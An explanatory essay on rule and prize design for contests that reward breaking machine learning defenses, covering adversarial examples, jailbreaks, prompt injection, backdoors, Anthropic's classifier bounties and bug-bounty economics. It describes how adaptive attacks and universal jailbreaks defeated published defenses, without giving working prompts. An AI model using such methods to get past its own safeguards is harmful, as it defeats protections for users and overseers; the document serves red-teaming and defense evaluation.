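# Incentive and rule design for break-it challenges against machine learning defenses

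## What is a break-it challenge, and what must its rules settle?

A break-it challenge is a contest, open or by invitation, whose organizer puts up a defended machine learning system and rewards people who defeat the defense. Cryptographers were already offering prizes for cracked ciphers in the 1980s, software companies pay for reported bugs, and since 2017 researchers and AI companies have run similar contests on image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents. The organizer wants to find out whether a defense that looks strong is strong. Whether the contest can show this depends largely on its rules, which must settle the size of the prize and who gets it, how long the contest runs, what attackers may see, what counts as a win, and who verifies it.

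### The basic terms

A defense is a model, filter or training method that its makers claim will withstand a stated kind of attack. The usual attack on image classifiers is the adversarial example, an input altered to make the model give a wrong answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the alteration can be too slight for a person to see.

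Language models brought other attacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example so that it gives instructions it would normally refuse to give. A universal jailbreak is one such strategy that works across a whole set of forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them in place of the user's request. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate the two by asking who is working against whom: the jailbreaker is a user working against the model's designer, while the injector is an outsider working against the user. (Usage varies. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, call the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection,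 because they also count injections that a user types in directly.)

An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training, by tampering with the training data or the model itself. The model then behaves normally until a trigger appears. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a small square of white pixels makes a classifier output whatever label the attacker chose.

Any claim about a defense needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may do and is trying to achieve. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and code, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Some black-box systems return a probability for every possible answer, and others return only the answer. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defense by someone who knows how it works. It doesn't require the weights, since a person who has read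 a description of a filter can tailor an attack to it through an ordinary chat window.

The win condition is the written test that an attack must pass to count as a break. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an output meets the win condition. A bounty is a payment promised for each qualifying break, or for the first one. Staking means attaching prize money to one defense, payable to whoever breaks it.

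### Why defenders' own tests mislead

In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that anyone can easily design a cipher that they can't break themselves, and that designers go wrong when they treat their own failure as evidence that the cipher is unbreakable. The same applies to machine learning defenses. People who build a defense have certain attacks in mind, and the defense is most likely to stop those. They also gain from finding no successful attack, because a low attack success rate makes a paper publishable or a product easier to sell, and searching for another month can only spoil the result. Even honest builders can make this mistake if they stop looking once the known attacks fail.

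Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network in the normal way, used its output probabilities as the labels for training a second, and deployed the second. During training they divided the networks' raw scores by a constant called the temperature, which they removed for deployment. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the defense cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45%.

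The defense lasted about eight months. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why the attack had failed. Training at a temperature of 100 had inflated the network's raw scores by a factor of nearly a hundred. The attack used those scores to choose which pixels to change, and at the new scale it gave weight to differences that had no effect on the final answer. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by the temperature, made two other minor changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against an undefended network, so distillation had added no security. A month later, they described three more attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), all of which succeeded on every image.

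The original test used Papernot's own attack, so the defenders knew how to attack a model, but they had not redesigned that attack for their new defense.

Other published defenses have failed too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single machine learning conference, all claimed to have white-box robustness. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide which way to push each pixel. Athalye and colleagues got around six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the threat model set out in each defense's own paper. One of the other two, a method that trains the model on adversarial examples, was about as robust as its inventors had claimed.

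The same has since happened with language model defenses. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the twelve defenses are meant to stop prompt injection by making the user's real request more prominent. Attacks from a benchmark's fixed list succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated search that adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

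Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker has to find only one way through a defense, while a defender has to show that there isn't one. Testing can't fully show that, but it can at least be done by people who want to find an attack. Kurakin and colleagues make this case for contests, which they say give weaker evidence than a mathematical proof but come much closer to real conditions than a test run by the defense's proposer.

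### Three ways to set one up

In a one-sided challenge, the organizer fixes the defense and anyone eligible may attack it. Nasr and colleagues ran one online with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on one of the two prompt-injection defenses just mentioned and 178 on the other. Because participants put all their effort into known targets, they can test them thoroughly, but the results cover only the defenses the organizer chose.

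A two-sided contest tests entries from defenders against entries from attackers. Google Brain's 2017 competition, which Kurakin and colleagues describe, had 107 defenses and 156 attack programs in its final round. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images and fed the results to the defenses. They ranked entrants by average score. The winning defense averaged 95% across all the attacks but scored 12% against the most effective one. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from the defense that finished 24th. Anyone concerned about a determined attacker should look at the worst-case score rather than the average.

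The attack programs in 2017 also could not query the defenses, so they had to produce images that might fool any model. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) considered this too easy on the defenders, so their 2018 contest let each attack query its target up to 1,000 times per image. They also changed a defense's score to the median, across images, of the smallest alteration with which any of the five best attacks fooled it. A separate 2018 proposal, on "unrestricted" adversarial examples, would have let attackers submit any image whose correct label people agreed on.

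A standing bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who breaks the system, often with no end date. Software bug bounties work this way, as do many of the jailbreak bounties that AI companies now run. This form suits a product in daily use, where the defense keeps changing and an old result may be weak evidence about the current version. The three forms mix in practice. A one-sided challenge can pay through a bounty, and a two-sided contest can keep its best defenses open to attack after it ends.

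### The case against contests

*The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998), an essay in the newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, is the classic criticism of break-it challenges. Companies at the time often offered large sums to anyone who could crack their product, then advertised the unclaimed prize as proof of security. Schneier thought this proved nothing, and gave three reasons.

One of Schneier's objections to cipher-breaking contests is that they are unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key, and they count any weakness they find as a result, even one with no practical use yet. A contest sponsor typically hands over an encrypted file, keeps the algorithm secret, and pays only for the decrypted text. Schneier's example is FEAL, a cipher from the mid-1980s whose designers ran this kind of contest, which nobody won. Cryptographers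 later broke FEAL repeatedly by several methods, and Schneier reports general agreement that it was badly flawed.

Another is that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest don't necessarily give the system 1,000 hours of scrutiny, because they may all try the same things, and they may not be any good. The organizer usually doesn't know what they tried or how skilled they were.

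Prize money is another problem. Schneier priced a competent cryptanalyst at $125 an hour, which he called conservative. At that rate, $10,000 buys two weeks of work, which isn't enough even to read through the code. A prize of $100,000 might be worth a look, and $1 million would be more attractive, but few companies could afford that much. The cryptanalyst also carries all the risk, since there may be no flaw, someone else may find it first, or the sponsor may refuse to pay. Skilled people do better with paid consulting, or by attacking systems where a break makes a good paper.

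A reader who replied to a mailing list that month, in *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that a successful breaker may keep quiet, wait for the product to ship, and exploit the flaw when it is worth more. Schneier raises a similar worry in his essay. He imagines a $10,000 prize for stealing a book from his house, and a burglar who gets in, looks around, and decides to come back when there is something better to take.

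These objections are strong against advertising an unclaimed prize but weaker against contests in general, and Schneier allowed for exceptions. In the essay, he praises the challenges run by the company RSA, which paid for factoring large numbers and for finding keys by brute force, because researchers already cared about those problems and the prize only drew attention to them. He also defends his own contest, which offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis of the cipher Twofish. The algorithm was public and completely specified, and the rules did not exclude useful results by defining winning narrowly. Schneier had an obvious interest in that example, but his exceptions still imply that much of the trouble lies in how sponsors write the rules.

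### A prize that preceded a real break

The best reply to Schneier is Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021), a contest launched before the method it tested was broken. SIKE let two computers agree on a secret key. It was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate in NIST's competition to choose new encryption standards. The challenge offered $5,000 for solving one deliberately small version of the problem and $50,000 for a somewhat larger one. Microsoft generated both versions during a live talk on June 9, 2021 and published the code it used. To claim a prize, a solver had to send an answer that matched a published digital fingerprint, along with a detailed account of the method and computing power used.

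Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the $5,000 on August 28, 2021. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru claimed the $50,000 on July 22, 2022, with a method that broke both the toy versions and the versions of SIKE proposed for actual use. Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, a post to a public forum on the new standards, relayed their running times on a single processor core: about four minutes for the smaller prize problem, six for the larger, and an hour for the smallest version proposed for actual use. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that the method also broke the larger proposed versions, the biggest in about 20 hours. NIST had moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition on July 5, as Castryck and Decru (2023) recall in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, 17 days before they claimed the prize.

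So a contest can end in a real break. This one avoided most of the problems Schneier complained about because the scheme was public, a program could check the answer, and a winner had to explain the method to the organizers.

It is much less clear that the money caused the break. At Schneier's hourly rate, $50,000 pays for ten weeks of work, which is not absurd, but the people who found the attack were already working on related problems. A second team found such an attack independently, and *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* mentions that one of them, Maino, had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas. A paper showing a flaw in a leading candidate standard would have been celebrated even without Microsoft's prize. This looks a lot like Schneier's account of the RSA challenges, where the prize drew attention to work that people wanted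 to do anyway.

The dates also support Schneier's most important point from 1998. The $50,000 prize went unclaimed for more than 13 months, although one processor core could have solved the problem in six minutes at any time with the right idea. SIKE's co-inventor David Jao called that idea "really unexpected" in Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*. If Microsoft had closed the challenge after a year, the larger problem would have been recorded as unbroken about six weeks before it was solved.

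### Two errors to prevent

A challenge can go wrong by accepting an invalid break. SIKE's organizers faced little risk of this, because a wrong answer would not have matched the fingerprint. Machine learning contests seldom have such a clear test. An attacker can fool an image classifier by changing the picture more than the threat model allows, or can get a language model to produce text that an automated grader marks as dangerous but a chemist would find useless. Software can easily block some invalid breaks. In the 2017 contest, the organizers' software limited the changes in every submitted image to the permitted amount before passing it to the defenses. Other cases need human review, and Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure that none exploited a weakness in the scoring.

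The opposite error is to call a defense unbroken when nobody able to break it has tried. FEAL's designers could have used their contest to make that claim. This error is harder to catch because the prize goes unclaimed whether fifty experts fail or none enter. Schneier judged how far to trust a system by how much analysis it had received. To provide that measure, a contest has to record who attacked, for how long and with what access. Ideally, this information goes in a registry, a lasting public record that links each claimed defense to the attacks people have tried on it.

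A strict win condition keeps out false breaks, but it also tends to exclude real weaknesses that nobody foresaw when writing it, and it gives good attackers a reason not to enter. A loose condition attracts more entrants, but the organizer ends up paying for things that aren't breaks.

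## How large must the prize be?

A prize has to persuade capable people to spend time looking for an attack that they may never find. Suppose an attacker expects to work for *h* hours, values each hour at *w* dollars, and puts the chance of winning a prize of *V* dollars at *p*. If money is the only motive, it makes sense to enter when

*p* × *V* > *h* × *w*

For example, a 5% chance of $20,000 is worth $1,000, which pays for 10 hours at $100 an hour. Schneier estimated that $10,000 buys two weeks of a cryptanalyst's time, assuming the cryptanalyst was sure to win. At the same $125 an hour, a 5% chance of $10,000 pays for four hours.

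Most attackers know roughly what an hour of their time is worth but can only guess their chance of winning. If the organizer pays only the first winner, each new entrant lowers everyone else's odds, so heavy publicity can deter people who have other offers. Attackers who dislike risk will want more than the break-even amount, while those who enjoy the puzzle or want the reputation will accept less.

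### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough about two of its contests to compare this calculation with what people did. Both contests tested Constitutional Classifiers, a defense in which separate models read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material.

The first was a bounty on a prototype, in which Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and limited entry to people it invited (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored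 at least half as high for detail as a typical answer from a model without safeguards, and the payment rose with the number of questions answered. Nobody got all ten with one jailbreak, but Anthropic still paid $95,000, including nearly $3,000 for answering a survey about hours worked.

Anthropic's blog post on the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), puts the effort at more than 3,000 hours over two months. Sharma and colleagues use that figure but also give a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The 3,000-hour figure looks like the bottom of that range, rounded down to be cautious.

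Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by cutting the usage logs into blocks of equal length and counting every block in which a participant sent at least one query. They chose the block length that best reproduced the hours reported by 69 participants in the survey, then resampled the survey answers many times to measure the uncertainty in the total. Excluding queries sent too fast for a human changed the mean by less than 150 hours. They acknowledge that participants may exaggerate how long they worked, which is a bigger concern. At 4,720 hours, the roughly $92,000 paid for jailbreaks comes to about $19 an hour, with a range of about $12 to $28.

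The second test was a public demo that ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. It opened without a prize, but on February 5 Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. HackerOne, the bug bounty platform that helped run the demo, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two entrants had used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, $25,000 more than it had promised.

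In all, 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours, so the payments came to about $15 an hour.

The prize may not have caused the breaks, even though they came three days after it was announced. Participants had also had five days to study a target that Anthropic left unchanged, and a puzzle that takes most of a week to solve will be solved late in the week with or without a prize. The approaching deadline may also have helped. Nobody ran the same demo without a prize, so the prize's effect can't be isolated. The prototype bounty is a poor comparison because it differed in many other ways. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, a winner needed ten answers instead of eight, and for most of the program participants got only one retry per report, while the demo gave them quick feedback from an automated grader.

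The demo does show that many people will attack a defense for very little money. The average participant earned $162 for about 11 hours of work, which would be worth about $1,100 at $100 an hour. Some participants may have overrated their chances or put a low value on their time, but many probably joined out of curiosity. The entry calculation matters more for people who would have to turn down paid work, and a contest needs some of them.

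### How many hours does a break take?

Anthropic's later bounties give some idea of how long attacks take to develop. In May 2025, the company raised the top reward to $25,000 (Anthropic, 2025). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe further campaigns that paid up to $35,000. They asked participants how long each attack had taken to develop. Against the older classifiers, four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each. Against a redesigned version, only one did, and it took 100 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak against the final version, but one spent 30 hours finding an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions.

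On those numbers, $35,000 looks generous, but they cover only people who succeeded. Thirty hours at $100 an hour cost $3,000, so an attacker would need only a 9% chance of the full reward to break even. All the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found that single serious attack. If everyone were equally skilled, finding one would take about 1,736 hours, and the break-even prize would be about $174,000. For someone certain to succeed in 30 hours, it would be $3,000. One attack is weak evidence for either number, but the right prize depends on how good the attackers are, which the organizer usually doesn't know.

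There is also direct evidence that a $35,000 bounty can miss attacks that exist. One of the intermediate versions screened conversations in two stages, and no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning one that got every question answered. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find such jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The reward may have been too small to attract those experts, or they may have had other reasons to stay out. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but the bounty results alone would have supported the same statement about the two-stage version.

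### Do larger rewards bring more reports?

Anthropic changed its classifiers and its rewards at the same time, so its results can't show what effect the extra money had. Software bug bounties provide better data. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated how the number of valid reports varied with the size of the bounty. They used records from August 2014 to January 2020 from HackerOne, where Ng worked. The data included more than 3,800 observations, each covering one company's program for one month. They controlled for factors such as the program's age, the company's industry and how quickly it fixed bugs.

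Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% higher bounty goes with 1% to 2% more reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. The median program received four valid reports a month, and doubling its bounty would add about half a report a month. Sridhar and Ng conclude that money is not the main motive for most hackers, who may want experience or a reputation, or want to help.

This estimate is probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because they couldn't account for how serious each bug was. Serious bugs pay more but take longer to find, so months with high average bounties may also have few reports. The researchers also corrected for reverse causation in two other variables but not in the bounty itself. If companies raise bounties when reports decline, the estimate will understate the effect of money. The typical bounty in the data was under $400, so the result is weak evidence about the effect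 of a $20,000 prize.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test. In July 2024 the researchers' employer, Google, raised the rewards in its main bug bounty program after barely changing them since 2013. The maximum for bugs in the most sensitive systems rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. The researchers compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it.

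| | Bugs per month, before | Bugs per month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| Most sensitive systems | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 | 7.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.50 | 5.66 | $5,064 | $11,567 | 2.16 |

The overall response is close to what Sridhar and Ng found, but it is many times larger for the most valuable bugs. The exact figure of 7.24 is unreliable because it rests on about six bugs before the change and 20 after, and its 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 32. When Wang and colleagues sorted bugs by severity instead of by the system affected, the elasticity for serious ones was only 0.26. Average payments are also a rough measure of price. In two other Google programs, the average payment rose 76% even though posted rewards didn't change, presumably because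 the mix of bugs changed.

Even so, the increase probably brought in more top-tier bugs. Their number jumped at the time of the change by more than chance would easily explain, which was not clearly true of the total number of bugs. Wang and colleagues also found an increase in top-tier bugs when they excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty program that October.

Hackers already in the program found many of the extra high-value bugs. The higher rewards attracted only a few newcomers, but those few were very productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report bugs they happen to come across and hardly respond to money, while a small group of professionals seek out programs that pay well. HackerOne's program managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about the size of the bounty and the best hackers care most.

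Google's experience suggests that a larger prize will improve the quality of a break-it challenge's entrants more than it raises their number. But some of Google's new talent may have come from other companies' programs, which Wang and colleagues believe did not raise their rewards much in the same period. If every organizer doubled its prize at once, each would probably gain less than Google did.

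### When attempts cost almost nothing

Both studies end before AI tools made attempts cheap. If an AI agent can produce and submit an attack for a dollar, even a one-in-10,000 chance of winning $20,000 is worth taking, and the organizer has to sort through all the failed attacks.

Bug bounties already have this problem. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after the flood. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Keverenge (2026) writes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered many of them invalid.

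OpenAI, by contrast, raised its rewards. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November the company more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges, on average, for all but the least serious software vulnerabilities. It also began to pay extra for high-quality reports, and said that a reliable demonstration of a bug helps its engineers fix it. (In its separate jailbreak bounty, OpenAI has doubled the top reward to $50,000.) Paying more for good evidence seems a better answer to junk reports than keeping the prize small, since a small prize also drives away professionals. Cheap automation also helps serious attackers, so the same prize may now buy a more thorough search.

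### Paying for success or for hours

An organizer could instead hire attackers by the hour. In the simplest case, the two methods cost the same. A $20,000 prize that an attacker has a 5% chance of winning costs the organizer $1,000 on average, the same as 10 hours of work at $100 an hour. But with a prize, the attacker carries the risk and works for nothing 19 times out of 20. Data & Society's *Bounty everything* (2022), a study of the working lives of bug bounty hunters, criticizes bounty programs for relying on insecure gig workers in this way.

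In practice, prizes can be much cheaper, because many people accept poor odds. At $100 an hour, the demo's 3,700 hours would have cost $370,000, nearly seven times the $55,000 Anthropic paid. But this counts a curious volunteer's hour as equal to a specialist's, which is the mistake Schneier warned about. At the same rate, $55,000 would have bought 550 hours from specialists, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. Attackers who found universal jailbreaks in the later bounties reported spending far less time than that, so 550 hours from the right person might have been enough.

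An organizer who pays by the hour has to choose attackers in advance, and it is hard to know who the right people are. The organizer also can't easily tell an expert who is stuck from one who isn't trying. A prize lets someone the organizer has never heard of enter and win. Hourly pay is better when nobody succeeds, because the organizer knows who looked and for how long, and can require a report on what they tried. After the prototype bounty, Anthropic had to reconstruct how long participants had worked from logs and a paid survey.

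Published comparisons tend to understate the cost of bounties. Sridhar and Ng cite an earlier analysis in which the average bug bounty program cost $85,000 a year, less than two software engineers in Britain, and found 156 distinct vulnerabilities. The $85,000 excludes platform fees and the staff time spent sorting reports.

Some organizers combine guaranteed pay with rewards for results. Sridhar and Ng describe how Google pays established hackers a retainer for taking part regularly, with bonuses for what they find, and quote a leading hacker who found this attractive. Wang and colleagues mention that in December 2024 Google offered a large grant to a small group of its best bug hunters, which drew their attention away from the ordinary bounty. Top attackers therefore seem to respond to such offers, although the evidence is only two examples from one rich company. Organizers of a break-it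 challenge could sensibly pay a few specialists for an agreed number of hours, require a written account from each, and keep a prize open to everyone else.

### Should a prize match the criminal price?

A common argument is that a prize should equal what a break is worth to a criminal or to a broker who buys unreported flaws, because otherwise the finder will sell it elsewhere. This argument applies to an attacker deciding where to sell a working break, which happens after the decision to enter the challenge. By then the attacker has already put in the hours and only has to compare offers.

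There is some evidence that outside offers matter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argues that companies whose flaws are easy to turn into money will receive fewer reports. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, and retailers about 1.4 fewer. They consider these estimates statistically weak and note that banks may simply be harder to break into.

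Google's experience suggests that bounties needn't fully match brokers' offers. Wang and colleagues note that these offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than bug bounties, although brokers want only a narrow range of flaws. Google's new rewards were still on the scale of bounties, yet reports of its most valuable bugs rose tenfold. HackerOne argues in *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of its work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, that price alone doesn't control the market, and that paying for better bug-finding tools is a more efficient way to use up attackers' stock of unknown flaws. HackerOne sells bounty programs, so it has an interest in the view that bounties needn't outbid criminals, but Google's data support the same view.

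One reason may be that many hackers would never sell to a criminal. Economists who model bug bounties usually assume a mixed population. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) includes both ethical and malicious hackers, and *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* describes a company facing a varied group who might misuse what they find. A higher prize can change the decision only for people who are willing to sell, and they also risk being arrested or cheated. The prize has to beat what a sale is worth to them given those risks, and that may be well below the advertised price.

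The value of a break also depends on whether anyone uses the system. Anthropic ran its prototype bounty on classifiers it had not yet released, so a jailbreak had no immediate criminal use, though someone could have kept it secret until the release. Many defenses in research papers protect nothing a criminal wants, but breaking one might take an expert just as many hours. It therefore makes more sense to base the prize on the cost of the attacker's time than on the break's criminal value, and to add to it when the system is in use and a buyer could profit from the break.

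## Should the first attack, the best attack or every attack be paid?

After fixing the size of the prize, an organizer must set rules for dividing it. Most break-it challenges use one of four payment rules or a mixture of them.

Under *first break takes all*, the first person to submit an attack that meets the win condition gets the whole prize. The SIKE challenge and Anthropic's public demo both had this rule, although Anthropic ended up paying four people. The rule rewards speed, but it gives nobody a reason to improve a crude attack that already qualifies, or to look for another attack after the first win.

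*Ranking at a deadline* means the organizer scores every entry on a closing date and pays the top few. This rewards quality to the extent that the score measures it. Attackers keep improving their attacks until the deadline, but they may also hold back their best work until the last day so that rivals can't see what they have to beat. People who don't expect to win a prize may never start.

With an *equal split*, everyone who has a valid break by the deadline gets the same share. Attackers can work slowly and still earn a share after a rival succeeds. But they have no reason to go beyond the minimum, and each new success shrinks everyone's share. A successful attacker also has an incentive to pass the attack to friends, or to open more accounts, and collect several shares.

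*Payment per distinct break* gives attackers a fixed sum, or a share of a pool, for each break that differs from the others. It can reward breadth or novelty, depending on how the rules define "distinct". It discourages attackers from working for a month on one difficult break when they could find several easy ones that each pay as much.

### Dividing $30,000 among three attackers

Suppose attackers in a 30-day contest try to make a chatbot answer ten forbidden questions. Any attack that gets at least three answers counts as a break. Ana gets three answers on day 5. Ben finds the same weakness on day 12 and gets five. Chloe finds a different weakness on day 25 and gets nine.

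| Payment rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who still has a reason to work after day 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First break takes all | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | Nobody |
| Ranking at the deadline, with prizes of $20,000 and $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $20,000 | All three |
| Equal split | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Ben and Chloe, until each has a break |
| $10,000 per distinct break, for up to three | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | All three, if they look for a new weakness |

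The rule would affect how long people keep working, which the payments in the table don't account for. If first break takes all and the organizer announces Ana's win, Ben and Chloe stop working on day 5, so the organizer never learns of Chloe's attack, which is by far the most serious. With an equal split, Chloe would probably stop at three answers, since nine pay no more. Under the ranking, Ana would try to improve on her three answers, because otherwise she ends up with nothing. Payment per distinct break leaves $10,000 for anyone who finds a third weakness, including Ana, but Ben may waste a week on a duplicate if he can't see what Ana submitted.

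A prize may also give people too little reason to continue. Suppose that on day 5 Chloe expects to need another 40 hours, which she values at $100 each. To justify that $4,000 of work, she needs at least a 20% chance of winning the $20,000 first prize, but a 40% chance of winning a $10,000 share. Rules that spread the money keep more people interested, but only if those people are fairly optimistic about their chances.

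### One prize or several?

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) examines how an organizer should divide a fixed sum between first place, second place and so on. In its model, each contestant knows their own ability but not anyone else's, and chooses how much effort to make. That effort is spent whether they win or lose. Whoever makes the most effort comes first. The organizer wants to maximize total effort.

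Effort is easier for stronger contestants, so they put in more of it and finish higher. If the organizer moves $1,000 from the first prize to the second, the strongest contestants work less, because they gain less by finishing first instead of second. Middling contestants work harder, because they are unlikely to come first but could win the larger second prize. The best division of the prize money depends on which effect is larger.

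Splitting the prize money makes the strongest contestants work less and weaker ones work more. Moldovanu and Sela prove that if every extra hour is as hard for a contestant as the last, the loss always outweighs the gain, whatever the spread of abilities, so the organizer should put all the money into one prize. In one of their examples, with three contestants, effort can be twice as hard for the weakest possible contestant as for the strongest. Their formulas imply that two equal prizes would then produce about 15% less effort than a single prize.

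The answer can change if each extra hour is harder to give up than the one before, as it is for someone who gives up free evenings first and then sleep. The strongest contestants are already working such long hours that a bigger first prize adds little to their effort, while the others can still add hours fairly easily. When Moldovanu and Sela assumed that the burden rises with the square of the effort, the best division was about 63% for first place and 37% for second, or roughly $19,000 and $11,000 out of $30,000. By their formulas, however, this split produces only about 4% more effort than a single prize.

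Some of the model's assumptions fit break-it challenges badly. It assumes that more effort always means a higher place, but an attacker can spend 100 hours and find nothing while someone else finds a break by luck in ten minutes. When nobody knows whether a break exists, everyone may score zero, which the model does not cover. The model fits better when a contest has many targets of varying difficulty, so that most serious entrants can score.

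Total effort is also the wrong goal for many organizers. Schneier complained that many hours from unskilled people may add little to a cracking contest, and in this model a second prize makes the less able contestants work more and the most able work less. An organizer who needs the most able people therefore has an additional reason to favor a large first prize. However, the model assumes that contestants don't mind risk. Moldovanu and Sela conjecture, without proving it, that several prizes would be better for contestants who dislike risk enough.

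### Sharing the prize and hiding successes

In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017) consider a possibility that Moldovanu and Sela leave out, that what the organizer wants may be impossible. Contestants in their model become less confident of success after each failed attempt, and also when they learn that rivals have failed.

An organizer who needs only one success can give the whole prize to the first person who succeeds and announce it immediately. Sharing the prize among everyone who succeeds and keeping successes secret can produce more work, but Halac and colleagues prove that neither change helps by itself. Sharing makes success less valuable, and secrecy makes people worry that someone has already won.

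Their simplest example has two contestants and two periods. In a version with invented numbers, Ana and Ben have up to two weeks to attack a defense for a $30,000 prize. They think there is a 50% chance that a break exists. If it does, each has a 50% chance of finding it in any week they work. A week's work costs $3,000.

Under the obvious rule, an attacker who succeeds in week one gets $30,000 if the other fails and $15,000 if both succeed, which averages $22,500. Each attacker has a 25% chance of success, because there is a 50% chance that a break exists and a 50% chance of finding it if it does. A week's work is worth $5,625 on average, and both attackers work.

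If the organizer announces nothing at the end of the week, Ana and Ben know that both have failed. They would both fail a quarter of the time if a break exists and every time if none does, so knowing this lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 20%. A second week is then worth 20% × 50% × $22,500, or $2,250, which is less than it costs, so they both quit.

Now suppose the organizer keeps successes secret and promises to split the prize equally between everyone who succeeds by the end of week two. If Ana fails in week one, she knows only that she failed, so she puts the chance that a break exists at one in three. If one exists, Ben has a 75% chance of finding it over the two weeks, so a success is worth $18,750 to Ana on average. Her second week is worth 1/3 × 1/2 × $18,750, or $3,125, so she and Ben both keep working.

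Secrecy alone would reduce the value of Ana's second week to $1,875, because the first successful attack would still win the whole prize and she could win in week two only if Ben had failed in week one. Sharing the prize without secrecy would leave the value at $2,250, because the two failures would be publicly known.

With these numbers, the combined rule raises the chance of finding an existing break from 75% to about 94%. But it only helps if a week's work costs between $2,250 and $3,125, which is a fairly narrow range. Below that, Ana and Ben would both carry on under the obvious rule, and above it, they would quit under either rule.

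The full model allows any number of contestants and lets them stop at any time. Halac and colleagues find that when the organizer announces successes and the first person to succeed wins the whole prize, extra contestants speed up the search but don't make it more likely to succeed. Contestants give up at the same level of doubt whatever the size of the group, and a larger group reaches that level sooner. When the organizer hides successes and everyone who succeeds shares the prize equally, extra contestants can raise or lower the chance of success. Across a wide class of contests, the best design splits the prize equally and announces the result once a certain number of people have succeeded.

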